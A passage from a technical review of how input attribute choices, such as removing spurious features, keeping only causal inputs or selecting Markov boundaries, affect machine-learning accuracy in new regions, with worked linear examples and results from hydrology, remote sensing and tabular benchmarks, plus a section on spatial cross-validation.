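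Two 2026 studies in other fields tested training models to predict extra information. *MetaPerch* trained a model that recognises animals by sound to also predict facts about each recording, such as its location and the other species in the background. Predicting most of these facts individually improved the model's score, by up to 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training the model to hide a fact instead did the most damage when that fact was the location or the background species. On new species, the model trained to predict these facts beat the ordinary model when there were few labelled examples per species but did worse when there were more.

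*Physics-Aware Auxiliary Losses Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization of a GNN Synthesizability Filter* (2026) trained a neural network on drug-like molecules to predict how easy they are to make. Training the network to predict simple physical properties as well made no significant difference on similar molecules, but it improved the results on a collection of natural products. The network learned to reproduce labels from an existing formula, so the experiment doesn't show that its predictions would match a chemist's experience in the laboratory.

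## Why removing attributes can increase the error

Removing an attribute that misleads a model in a new region sometimes helps, as it did with the coordinates in the cropland task. But a network with only five attributes failed in the Northwest, where a much larger set did well. Removing an attribute can increase the error if it contained information that no other input contains, or if the model then relies too much on the attributes that take over its role. The model may also make different predictions where the training data leave gaps, even if the removed attribute added no information.

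### Lost information and substitutes

In the earlier linear example, a₁ was mean rainfall and a₂ was forest fraction, with an effect θ₂ of 0.5. Their correlation was 0.95 in the training region and zero in the new one. If we remove a₂ and train again, the coefficient of a₁ changes from θ₁ to θ₁ + 0.95θ₂, because rainfall now also serves as a sign of forest. To see what this substitution does, we can compare the retrained model with one that also lacks a₂ but keeps the correct coefficient for a₁. With ample training data, they add these squared errors:

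| Model without a₂ | Training region | New region |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of a₁ stays at θ₁ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Coefficient of a₁ after retraining | 0.024 | 0.48 |

The errors in the first row come only from lost information. Retraining removes nine-tenths of this error in the training region, so forest fraction would seem almost unnecessary if the model were tested only there. In the new region, where rainfall is no longer a sign of forest, retraining nearly doubles the error.

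### The smallest weights that fit

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies a case in which the removed input adds no information. It analyses linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. If such a model has more weights than training examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the examples exactly, and the training method determines which set the model ends up with.

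The usual method, gradient descent, starts with weights at or near zero and changes them step by step to reduce the training error. For squared error, each step changes the weights θ by

−2η Σᵢ (θ·zᵢ − yᵢ) zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the list of inputs for training example i, yᵢ is its target and η sets the step size. Every step is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so if no training basin has a glacier, for example, the weight on glacier cover stays at zero.

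Any other set of weights that fits exactly differs from this one by a vector v perpendicular to every training input. By Pythagoras' theorem, its sum of squared weights is larger by the sum of the squared entries of v. Gradient descent from zero therefore reaches the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Khani and Liang assume that training finds this solution.

### One training place and two new regions

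Suppose the target is exactly 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, so the true weights on the three inputs are (2, 2, 2). A fourth input, s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, adds no information because the other three determine it. Khani and Liang call s a *spurious feature* and the other inputs *core features*. The training data contain only one place, with core features (1, 0, 0), s = 1 and a target of 2.

Without s, the smallest weights that fit are (2, 0, 0), whose squares add up to 4. With s, the model can fit the same target by giving z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, and the squares then add up to only 2. If we replace s by its definition, the prediction becomes

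z₁ + (z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃) = 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃

The effective weights are thus (2, 2, −2). Neither z₂ nor z₃ varied in the training data, yet the model's weight for z₂ is exactly right and its weight for z₃ has the wrong sign.

| New place | True target | Prediction without s | Prediction with s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Removing s raises the squared error from 0 to 4 in a region of places like (1, 1, 0), but lowers it from 16 to 4 in a region of places like (1, 0, 1). If z₂ and z₃ vary independently around zero, removing s increases the expected squared error exactly when the variance of z₂ is more than three times that of z₃. Both models fit the training place perfectly, so comparing their training errors can't show whether removing s will increase the error in a new region.

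### The general condition

The same reasoning works for any number of inputs. We can split the inputs of a new place into a weighted sum of the training inputs and a remainder u that is perpendicular to all of them. Both models predict the first part correctly, so only u can cause error. Let θ now be the true weights of the target and β the weights that define s. The remainder then contributes t = θ·u to the target and q = β·u to s.

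The model without s ignores the remainder, so its error is t. The model with s gives s some weight w, so its error is t − wq. Removing s therefore increases the mean squared error exactly when

w² · mean(q²) < 2w · mean(tq)

Khani and Liang write this with matrices. If Π projects inputs onto the directions found in the training data, I is the identity matrix and Σ is the average of zzᵀ in the new region, then

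w = βᵀΠθ / (1 + βᵀΠβ)

mean(tq) = βᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)θ

mean(q²) = βᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)β

The best weight for s in the unseen directions is mean(tq)/mean(q²), and removing s increases the error if this weight has the same sign as w and is more than half the size of w. The threshold of one half also applied to an attribute whose effect changes between regions. In the example, w is 1, and the best weight is 1 at (1, 1, 0) but −1 at (1, 0, 1).

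The training data determine w but not t, which depends on true weights that we can't recover from the data. We therefore can't check the condition without measurements of the target in the new region or some other knowledge of how it responds there. Khani and Liang prove that knowing in general how the target and s depend on the core features is not enough either. With at least four core features and few enough examples, they can construct a training set and two test sets such that removing s increases the error on one test set and reduces it on the other. They can do this even if the target and s depend on entirely different core features. The only exception is when s is proportional to the target, in which case removing it never helps.

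### Balanced data and several spurious features

A common precaution is to collect balanced data, in which the spurious feature and the target are unrelated. Khani and Liang show that a model trained on such data can still use the spurious feature. In one of their examples, the target is z₁ + z₃ and the spurious feature s is z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄. The two training places are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Their targets are 1 and 0, but s is 1 in both, so s alone cannot distinguish them. The model still gives s a weight of 1/3, because this allows smaller weights overall.

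The first two test places below are from the paper. The other two are added here to show the opposite result.

| Test place | s | True target | Prediction without s | Prediction with s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| (0, 2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| (0, −2, 1, −4) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1, 1, −4) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Each pair has the same values of s and the target as the training data. Removing s reduces the error in the first pair and increases it in the second. Comparing an attribute with the target, in the training region or even in the new one, is therefore not enough to decide whether to remove it, because the effect of removing it also depends on the other inputs.

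When a model has several spurious features, removing one can increase the weight on another. Suppose again that the single training place is (1, 0, 0) and the true weights are (2, 2, 2), but that there are now two spurious features, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. With both included, the model gives z₁, s₁ and s₂ a weight of 2/3 each, so its effective weights are (2, −2, −2). Without s₂, the weight on s₁ rises to 1 and the effective weights become (2, −3, 0). At (1, 1, 0), where the true target is 4, this lowers the prediction from 0 to −1. Removing s₁ as well would raise the prediction to 2. Someone who removes harmful attributes one at a time may therefore see the error rise after the first removal and stop too early.

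### What the theory assumes

These results apply to linear models trained on data without noise, with core features that determine the target exactly. They also require gaps in the training data. With 531 basins, a linear model with 27 attributes would normally have no such gaps, and under the other assumptions it would predict perfectly with or without a redundant attribute. A neural network can combine attributes in far more ways than a few hundred basins can test, so gaps remain, but these formulas don't determine how it will fill them.

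The outcome also depends on units. If we multiplied s by 10 in the first example, the effective weights would change from (2, 2, −2) to about (2, 4, −4). If we divided s by 10, they would be almost (2, 0, 0), as if we had removed s. How researchers scale an attribute can therefore matter as much as whether they include it.

Real attributes rarely repeat the other inputs exactly, so the information lost by removing one usually contributes to the increase in error too. The remedy depends on the cause. A summary of the research from the Stanford AI Lab recommends more informative inputs where the core features are noisy or incomplete, and more varied training data where the existing data has gaps.

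### Lipstick and earrings

Khani and Liang also tested removal with neural networks. In one experiment, they used a small network to judge from a photograph whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. One version also received a yes-or-no input for whether the celebrity wore earrings. They trained the networks on 1,000 labelled photographs, tested them on 10,000 and averaged the results over 50 runs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

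| Group | Share of people | With earrings entry | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Only earrings | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Only lipstick | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| All | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 |

People with earrings were almost five times as likely to wear lipstick as not. Removing the earrings attribute reduced accuracy for people who fit this pattern and increased it for those who didn't. Overall accuracy fell by one percentage point because 68% of people fit the pattern. If the four combinations of earrings and lipstick were equally common and the accuracy for each stayed the same, removing the attribute would raise overall accuracy from 73.3% to 77.6%. Another region might have a different mix of cases, which can change whether removing an attribute helps or hurts overall accuracy.

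The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of gap filling, because the earrings entry may have helped where a photograph didn't show the lips clearly. A test with pairs of handwritten digits has a similar weakness. The network had to recognise the left digit, and one version also received the correct label of the right digit, which was usually the same as the left. The difference in accuracy between the two versions shrank with more training data. More data leave fewer gaps to fill, but they also make a network better at recognising the left digit from its image, so the extra label helps less.

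The photographs also provide some evidence that a network relies more on its remaining inputs when one is removed. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from a network that had used both hair colour and earrings as inputs, its accuracy for people with only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. The share of photographs it classified correctly whichever value the earrings entry had fell from 68.5% to 66.7%, so it was relying on that entry slightly more.

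Removing an attribute need not change how the model fills gaps. Khani and Liang used the network with the earrings entry to label 50,000 further photographs, then trained a network without the entry on both the true and the predicted labels. This network reached 83.2%, close to the original's 83.5%. In-N-Out uses predicted labels in a similar way. In the linear theory, the model without the attribute reproduces the original model's predictions exactly, including the wrong ones, so it would still predict 0 at (1, 0, 1).

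### Stream temperature at unmonitored sites

Removing attributes increases the error less when the remaining attributes overlap more with the ones removed. Willard and Varadharajan (2024) compared several attribute sets for predicting daily stream temperature at 580 sites in the United States that they treated as unmonitored. The median error was 1.43 °C with 274 attributes, 1.46 °C with 21 that experts had chosen for an earlier study, and 1.47 °C with another set of 25. Removing more than nine-tenths of the attributes thus raised the median error by at most 0.04 °C. In another comparison, dropping the attributes raised it from 1.47 to 1.78 °C.

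Most of the 274 attributes evidently added little information to the short lists. The models with fewer attributes also relied more on each one, as we would expect if the remaining attributes supply the information from those removed. This did little harm here, but Willard and Varadharajan split the sites by record length, not by region. Many test sites therefore probably had training sites nearby, and attributes that vary together at the training sites would also do so at the test sites.

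The study that supplied the 21 attributes, *Deep learning approaches for improving prediction of daily stream temperature* (2021), reports overfitting to attributes, so even a short list chosen by experts may still lead to overfitting. It also concludes that the inputs don't adequately describe some influences, such as geology and wetlands. Varadharajan, Willard and Ciulla (2025) compared four kinds of model in *The case for using low-complexity models and ensembling approaches for hydrological predictions* and again found that simpler models sometimes predict about as well as ones that use all the available data.

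Blurring attributes with random noise is a milder change than removing them. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) tests this with a process-based river model, which uses attributes to set its physical parameters. The model's score in held-out catchments kept rising as the noise increased well beyond the researchers' standard level, and it rose most where the model had performed poorly. The researchers held out individual catchments, so the result might differ for a whole region.

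### Soil, climate and terrain across Europe

Brood, Dumeur and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Generalization of Satellite Image Time Series Foundation Models*, did test whole regions. They trained encoders, networks that turn a year or more of satellite images into a list of numbers, on unlabelled images from all over Europe. They then fitted a linear classifier to each encoder's output in one region and applied it in another. One task was to identify six kinds of tree, and the other seven kinds of crop. Some encoders also received terrain, climate or soil data as inputs.

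The table gives the macro F1 score in each test region, averaged over classifiers from the other regions in the same task. This score counts both missed and false identifications, gives every class equal weight and has a maximum of 100.

| Extra inputs | Trees, Poland | Trees, Germany | Trees, France | Crops, Austria | Crops, Denmark | Crops, France (first area) | Crops, France (second area) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
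| Terrain | 48.0 | 38.3 | 45.5 | 50.2 | 51.9 | 51.3 | 41.1 |
| Climate | 42.7 | 35.5 | 33.5 | 43.3 | 46.8 | 51.6 | 42.9 |
| Soil | 48.3 | 38.3 | 27.7 | 48.7 | 53.5 | 51.6 | 37.8 |
| None | 43.8 | 36.1 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 52.6 | 54.6 | 42.8 |

For trees, leaving out soil lowered the score by 4.5 points in Poland but raised it by 16.5 in France. Leaving out terrain lowered the score in all three tree regions. For crops, it lowered the score by 4.4 points in Austria, the only alpine crop region, but raised it slightly in the other three. Climate was the only kind of data whose removal never lowered the score. Yet adding climate data gave the best average scores within the training regions, at 79.9 for trees and 80.4 for crops, compared with 71.6 and 78.2 without extra inputs.

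Brood and colleagues suspect that the classifiers learned links between climate or soil and vegetation that don't hold elsewhere. The French tree labels describe pure stands, whereas the German and Polish ones give the dominant species of a stand. This difference probably lowered all the French tree scores, but it doesn't readily explain why adding soil data lowered them so much further. Differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

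The researchers also removed the soil data from the inputs and trained the encoder to predict them instead. Compared with using no soil data at all, this raised the tree score from 43.8 to 52.0 in Poland and from 36.1 to 42.3 in Germany, but lowered it from 44.2 to 40.9 in France.

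## Whether choosing only causal attributes solves the problem

Soil data helped classifiers recognise trees in Poland but hurt them in France, so testing an attribute in one region doesn't reliably show whether it will help in another. A common proposal is to give a model only the direct causes of its target. A model that predicts river flow would then use rainfall, which makes rivers flow in every region, but not the width of the river's channel. Width predicts flow mainly because flowing water carved the channel, and engineers can widen a channel without adding water. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey, gives the usual justification that causal inputs tend to remain stable across *domains*. A domain is a group of data with a common origin, such as a region, a hospital or a school.

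### The argument for causes

Suppose that the target follows

y = f(z) + ε

where z contains all its direct causes and ε is noise independent of them. In a new region, the inputs may change by any amount, but f and the noise stay the same. A model that has learned f then has the same expected error everywhere. A model that also relies on other inputs can have an unlimited error, because those inputs can change without limit while the target stays the same. No model therefore has a smaller error than f in the worst possible region.

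This guarantee concerns only the worst region, and it requires measurements of every direct cause. A small example shows how much depends on these two conditions. Let c be a basin's mean rainfall, y its mean flow and e the width of its channel, in suitable units, with

y = c + ε

e = y + η

where ε and η are independent and have variance 1. The best model given only rainfall predicts c. The best model given both inputs predicts (c + e)/2, because each is an equally good estimate of the flow. These are their expected squared errors:

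| Change in the new region | Rainfall only | Rainfall and channel width |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| Any change in rainfall | 1 | 0.5 |
| Channels wider by 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Channels wider by 3 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Unmeasured groundwater adds 3 to the flow | 10 | 2.75 |

Including channel width increases the error only if the width shifts by more than √2, or about 1.4. If the shift is smaller, leaving width out increases the error, even though width isn't a cause. In the last row, the model with only the causal input does much worse because the wider channels reflect some of the extra water that rainfall can't account for.

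### Methods for finding stable inputs

Researchers rarely know all the causes of a target, so they have developed methods that look for them by comparing several training regions. Jonas Peters and colleagues introduced *invariant causal prediction* (ICP) in 2016. For every subset S of the inputs, ICP tests whether the target has the same distribution given those inputs in every region k. It then names the inputs that belong to all the subsets that pass:

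Ŝ = ⋂ { S : P_k(y | x_S) is the same for every k }

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) tests which subsets of inputs have the same relationship to the output in every training region, then selects the inputs shared by all the subsets that pass. If two training regions differ in rainfall and only one has engineered channels, only the subset containing rainfall alone passes, so ICP correctly selects rainfall. If the two regions are alike, every subset passes, including the empty one, and ICP selects nothing. If one region also has unmeasured groundwater, no subset passes. ICP therefore needs regions that differ enough to expose false causes but don't differ in unmeasured causes. Testing every subset also becomes impractical with many inputs, since 26 attributes have about 67 million subsets.

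*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids this search. It learns a transformation φ of all the inputs and a predictor f that uses the result:

minimise Σ_k R_k(f∘φ), such that f is the best predictor from φ in every region k

Here R_k is the average error in training region k. In the river example, a transformation that keeps only rainfall satisfies the condition, because the same prediction rule is best everywhere. One that keeps only channel width doesn't, because the best rule differs between natural and engineered channels.

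Exact solutions are hard to compute, so the usual version of IRM adds a penalty when rescaling the predictions would reduce the error in any region. For a linear model, this amounts to one equation per region, so six training regions would give only six equations for the weights of 26 attributes. That generally leaves many solutions, including some that use misleading attributes. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues identified major failure cases of IRM in 2021.

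Risk extrapolation (REx), from the same year, favours models whose errors are similar in all training regions. Its usual form minimises

Σ_k R_k + β · variance of the R_k

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This can count against a correct model if rivers in one region are simply harder to predict. Hidden causes are a problem for both methods. In the simulation by Reddy and colleagues where a regression on pooled data gives the wrong direction, IRM and REx behaved similarly.

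Early benchmark results were also discouraging. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared such methods on images and found none that systematically beat ordinary training on the pooled data. In 2023, Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt reported similar results on tabular data with their new benchmark, TableShift.

### Sixteen tasks with held-out domains

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested directly whether models using only causal inputs generalise better. They used 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks, 14 of them from TableShift, on subjects such as health, employment, education and politics. Three tasks hold out part of the United States for testing. For example, the income models were tested on New England after being trained on the rest of the country. Many other tasks hold out a social or medical group, such as people without a high school diploma.

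For each task, the researchers sorted the inputs using published research, government information and advice from a medical practitioner. The examples below are for predicting whether someone has a high income.

| Group | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the target, and the reverse is hard to argue | Age, sex, race, place of birth |
| Arguably causal | All causal inputs, plus any that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them | Education, occupation, hours worked |
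| Anti-causal | The target almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | Medicaid coverage, looking for work |
| Other | No clear direct causal link | Marital status, survey year |

The causal group was often very small. The income task had 23 inputs, of which four were causal and 15 arguably causal. The hospital mortality task had 7,491, of which five were causal and 1,445 arguably causal.

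Nastl and Hardt trained boosted trees, several neural networks and methods designed for robustness on each set of inputs. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, they added five causal methods, including IRM and REx. They tried 50 settings for each method and chose among them by accuracy in the training domains. For the main comparison, they trained about 42,000 models.

Models with all inputs had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, both in the training domain and in the new one, although some differences were within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal inputs did at least as well as those with only the causal inputs in every task. In seven tasks, models with only causal inputs did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone.

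The result was consistent across tasks, but the size of the gap varied widely. For income, the accuracies that Nastl and Hardt plot for New England range from about 60% to about 80%, and using all inputs gives the highest. For diabetes and unemployment, accuracies in the new domain span only about one percentage point, even including a model that always gives the most common answer, so the choice of inputs hardly mattered.

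Causal inputs did not make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less from the home domain to the new one when models used all inputs than when they used only causal ones. Accuracy fell less with causal inputs only in the hospital mortality task, where the models simply predicted the most common answer.

Five tasks had anti-causal inputs. Models using only these inputs did no better in the training domain than always guessing the most common answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding the anti-causal inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks, as adding channel width does in the river example when the shift is small.

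### How much the non-causal inputs added

Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison on several of these tasks and published average accuracies. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers in the training domains and then in the new domains. Group DRO is a method that minimises the error in the worst training domain.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
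| XGBoost | 81.2 / 69.9 | 84.8 / 76.7 | 85.2 / 77.0 |
| Neural network | 80.5 / 69.7 | 81.9 / 73.8 | 83.6 / 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.9 / 69.6 | 83.8 / 73.5 | 78.4 / 72.3 |
| IRM | 67.9 / 61.2 | 68.2 / 63.0 | 71.2 / 64.9 |
| REx | 54.4 / 56.6 | 62.3 / 63.5 | 59.7 / 63.1 |

Most of the gain came from adding the arguably causal inputs. For XGBoost, they raised accuracy in new domains by 6.8 points, and the remaining inputs raised it by only 0.3. For the neural network, the remaining inputs raised accuracy in the training domains by 1.7 points but lowered it in new domains by 0.6. These averages come from five random settings per method, so differences of a point or less may not mean much. The experiments therefore seem to be strong evidence against a strict causal selection, but only weak evidence against dropping inputs that have no plausible effect on the target.

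The low scores for IRM are harder to interpret. When Reddy and colleagues tuned the methods on five tasks, IRM averaged 65.5% in new domains, compared with 80.9% for an ordinary neural network. On income, IRM scored exactly 60.20% in New England in every run, which suggests that it predicted the same answer for everyone. If so, training failed, and the result can't show whether stable inputs would have helped. In Nastl and Hardt's experiments, the causal methods mostly performed between ordinary models with causal inputs and ordinary models with arguably causal inputs, and never better than the models with arguably causal inputs.

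### Checks for wrongly sorted inputs

People can disagree about what causes income or diabetes, so Nastl and Hardt tested whether their results depended on how they had sorted the inputs. They removed causal inputs one at a time, and separately added single inputs to the arguably causal group. With one exception, no reduced causal group beat the full set of inputs in the new domain. The enlarged groups did about as well as the original arguably causal group, or better.

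They also drew 500 random subsets of the inputs for each of 14 tasks. Only a few did significantly better than the full set, all in the same exceptional task. Better subsets are therefore unlikely to be common, but the sample may have missed rare ones. The income task alone has about eight million possible subsets, and the sample covered fewer than one in 10,000 of them.

The exception was the ASSISTments task, in which models predict whether a pupil at a new school will answer a question correctly. Every subset of inputs that beat the full set lacked the code for the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. The skill clearly affects whether a pupil succeeds, so here the harmful input was a cause. Nastl and Hardt couldn't explain this, but they note that the mix of skills differs greatly between the training schools and the new ones. Models may have learned too little about skills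 that were rare in training.

Algorithms that search for causes automatically did no better than the researchers' own sorting. ICP identified causes in only one of the six tasks where it was practical to run. Of two older algorithms, PC identified causes in four of 14 tasks and FCI in one. Both identified high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, though the researchers consider it an effect. Another algorithm, run on a sample of 1,000 people, identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

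### Why the result differs from the Southwest

The river networks given the full set of attributes did worst when Feng and colleagues held out the Southwest, but the income models given every input never did clearly worse than those given only the causal ones. One reason is that the income models trained on far more data, roughly 970,000 people with 23 inputs, so useless inputs could do little harm. The river networks had only a few hundred basins with 26 attributes.

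The domains also differ less than physical regions do. New England has many people whose age, education and occupation resemble those of people elsewhere. If two domains contain the same combinations of inputs and differ only in how common each combination is (a covariate shift), the best prediction for each combination is the same in both. Nastl and Hardt suggest a similar explanation for their results. This explanation doesn't apply to a dry, mountainous region if the training data contain no dry mountains.

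Their simulations support the view that using more inputs works better when shifts are mild. They trained models on 1,000 examples from systems with known causes and then shifted one part of each system by increasing amounts. Using all the inputs gave the best accuracy except when only the anti-causal inputs shifted and the shift was large. In that case, using only the causal inputs was most accurate.

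Choosing only causal attributes can also reduce accuracy because some causes aren't measured. When Nastl and Hardt removed non-causal attributes one at a time, accuracy in the new domain dropped significantly without some of them, including marital status and employer health insurance in the income task. These attributes probably reflect social and economic circumstances that the survey didn't record. This explanation is consistent with Reddy and colleagues' 2025 theory of hidden causes.

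A rule of keeping only causal attributes often excludes few of those that describe a place. Slope, soil, forest cover and mean rainfall all plausibly affect a river's flow, so the rule would have kept almost all of the 26-attribute set that failed in the Southwest. It would have excluded coordinates, which don't cause crops to grow and which lowered accuracy in the cropland task of Xie and colleagues. But it would have kept the climate data that lowered accuracy on land cover in Africa, because climate affects vegetation.

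A model can still overfit to a causal attribute or extrapolate poorly from it, and the attribute's effect may depend on local conditions. Nastl and Hardt give the example that smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but much less in California. If a cause has less than half the effect in the new region that it had in the training region, including it can increase the error, just as including a non-causal attribute can.

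### Replies and newer evidence

Nastl and Hardt accept the theory behind causal inputs and question only whether its assumptions hold in typical tabular data. They also describe a medical case where causal reasoning should help. Hospital records showed that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A model trained on these records could wrongly recommend treating asthma patients at home. The prediction that they are at low risk would then fail, because they would no longer get the intensive care that lowered their risk. Predicting river flow after people cut down a forest is a similar problem, since the model has to capture the effect of the trees themselves.

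Supporters of causal inputs continue to report good results. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) describes a model that uses only inputs identified as causes. The model was trained on patients aged 75 or younger and predicted accurately for older ones. The paper repeats the worst-case guarantee but acknowledges that other inputs may contain information that the causal ones lack. Its result shows that causal inputs can be enough for a new age group, but not that they work better than using all the inputs.

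*CAFE* (2026) uses causes less strictly. It combines existing inputs into new ones, using an estimated causal structure to guide the combinations rather than to filter inputs out. On US census data, models trained in California and tested in Texas or Ohio, or trained on data from 2014 and tested on data from 2018, kept 91% to 95% of their original performance. In two of these three tests, models given inputs built by a rival method that relies on correlations did worse than models given only the original inputs. Extra inputs can therefore do harm even in survey data, at least when a method constructs them to fit the training domain. However, the percentage kept is a limited measure, because a model that scores poorly in its training domain can also keep most of its performance elsewhere.

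Another line of research selects the *Markov boundary* instead of only the direct causes. It consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Under standard assumptions, this is the smallest set of inputs that contains all the information available in the inputs about the target. Because it includes effects, it can contain more information about the target than the causes alone.

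Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, tested this set on 3,450 artificial tasks with 40 to 1,000 inputs and 1,000 examples each. Giving a model the true Markov boundary instead of all inputs reduced the typical error by 35% for ridge regression, 24% for a neural network, 12% for TabPFN and 4% for XGBoost. The benefit was largest when many inputs were redundant.

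For ordinary linear regression, their formula for the cost of estimating p coefficients from n examples is

σ² · p / (n − p − 1)

provided that the inputs include the whole boundary and the noise has variance σ². With 531 basins, this cost is about 5% of the noise variance for 26 attributes and 1% for five. With 53 basins, it is 100% and 11%. A correct short list therefore matters far more when there are few places.

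That list is hard to find. Algorithms that estimate the boundary from data ran out of computing time on the largest tasks, where the true boundary would have helped most. On tasks with 200 inputs, the most reliable algorithm's estimates improved ridge regression 98.9% of the time but TabPFN only 37.4%. In every comparison that Wan and colleagues report, omitting an input in the boundary harmed performance more than adding a redundant one. More data reduces the harm from a redundant input, but it can't restore information that the remaining inputs lack.

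These tasks had no distribution shift, so their results may understate how much redundant attributes worsen predictions in a new region, where attributes that vary together in the training region may no longer do so.

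## Testing input sets on whole regions held out

Neither using few attributes nor using only causal ones gives the best predictions in every region, so a practitioner with measurements from several regions can test candidate input sets by repeatedly training a model on some places and predicting the others. This procedure is *cross-validation* if it holds out every place exactly once, and each group of places held out together is a *fold*. In *spatial cross-validation*, each fold is a separate area rather than a random selection of places. The choice between random and spatial folds can change which input set scores best.

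### Why random folds favour attributes that reveal location

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) trained a random forest to predict forest biomass, the mass of living trees per hectare. Their data covered about 60,000 one-kilometre squares in five central African countries, and the 36 inputs came from satellite images and maps of climate and terrain. With random folds, R² was 0.53. When the researchers held out each of 44 clusters of neighbouring squares in turn, R² fell to 0.14. The typical error was then 77.5 tonnes per hectare, hardly better than the 82 from always predicting the training average.

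They also removed all training squares within a chosen distance of each test square. R² was 0.50 without this buffer, about 0.15 with a buffer of 50 kilometres and practically zero beyond 100 kilometres. At every distance, a random forest given only the squares' coordinates did about as well as the one with 36 inputs.

Together, the 36 inputs reveal location, although none of them is a coordinate. When Ploton and colleagues predicted the coordinates from the inputs, the typical error was only about 25 kilometres. Squares up to about 120 kilometres apart tend to have similar biomass, so a model that can locate a square this closely can predict its biomass well by copying values from nearby training squares.

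A model that copies the most similar training place has an error of 2V(1 − c), as given earlier, and a model without attributes has an error of V. Which one does better depends on the distance to the training places. Suppose the most similar training place is also the nearest, and the correlation c falls with distance d, in kilometres, as e^(−d/50). In a random test where the nearest training place is 5 kilometres away, copying has an error of 0.19V. In a region 100 kilometres from any training place, its error is 1.73V. The two models have equal errors at about 35 kilometres, so any test at shorter distances favours copying, even though the model without attributes is better for that region.

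### Drawing the regions

*Choosing blocks for spatial cross-validation* (2025) found that the size of the held-out areas mattered far more than their shape or the number of folds. The study used 1,426 artificial datasets of chlorophyll, a measure of algae, in the Baltic Sea. The measurement locations came from real research cruises, which cover the sea unevenly. Because the values were artificial, the true error over the whole sea could be calculated. Random folds underestimated this error by 5% to 54%, depending on the model and the error measure. Large blocks gave closer estimates, and holding out whole subbasins of the sea worked best overall.

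The study also examined which of three models would be selected under each test: a simple linear formula, a random forest using satellite measurements, or the same random forest with coordinates added. The linear formula had the smallest true error in at least 97% of the datasets, but with random folds the model with coordinates scored best in over 99% of them. With subbasins as folds, it still scored best in over 50% by one error measure and over 80% by another. When only the two models without coordinates were compared, tests with large blocks identified the better one in more than 98% of datasets. Holding out large areas reduces the bias towards location inputs but doesn't remove it, which is a reason to leave coordinates out of the candidate sets.

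Neighbouring regions may also be very similar near their shared border. Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues (2026), in *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage*, tested the effect of removing training data near the border. They divided part of Romania's Carpathians into six blocks and trained models to recognise old-growth forest. Every main input set included terrain and distance to roads. The largest set added 128 numbers per location from TESSERA, a model that summarises satellite measurements. Others added 64 numbers from AlphaEarth, a similar model, or 22 conventional satellite measurements.

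The input set with TESSERA scored 0.84, where guessing scores 0.21 and a perfect model scores 1. It scored 0.08 higher than both the conventional measurements and AlphaEarth, and beat them in all six test blocks. When the researchers removed training data within 10 kilometres of the test block, its lead shrank to 0.04 over the conventional measurements, which it beat in five blocks, and 0.03 over AlphaEarth, which it beat in four. The 95% intervals for both leads included zero. Scores fell further than when the researchers removed the same number of training parcels at random, so the smaller training set can't explain the whole drop.

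All three kinds of satellite data still improved the score by at least 0.21 over terrain and roads alone. The stricter test therefore cast doubt on the advantage of the largest set, but it didn't suggest that extra inputs were useless. Ten kilometres within one mountain range is a short distance, however. Someone who wants to predict river flow a thousand kilometres from the nearest gauge needs held-out regions of a similar size.

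### The median and the worst region

Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, note that a single score for a whole map hides differences between continents and climate zones. A single score for an input set also hides differences between regions. The table below summarises Brood and colleagues' crop results in four European test regions. The last column gives each set's largest shortfall, in points, from the best set in the same region.

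| Extra inputs | Median score | Lowest score | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | 50.8 | 41.1 | 3.3 |
| Climate | 45.1 | 42.9 | 6.9 |
| Soil | 50.2 | 37.8 | 5.1 |
| None | 49.2 | 42.8 | 4.4 |

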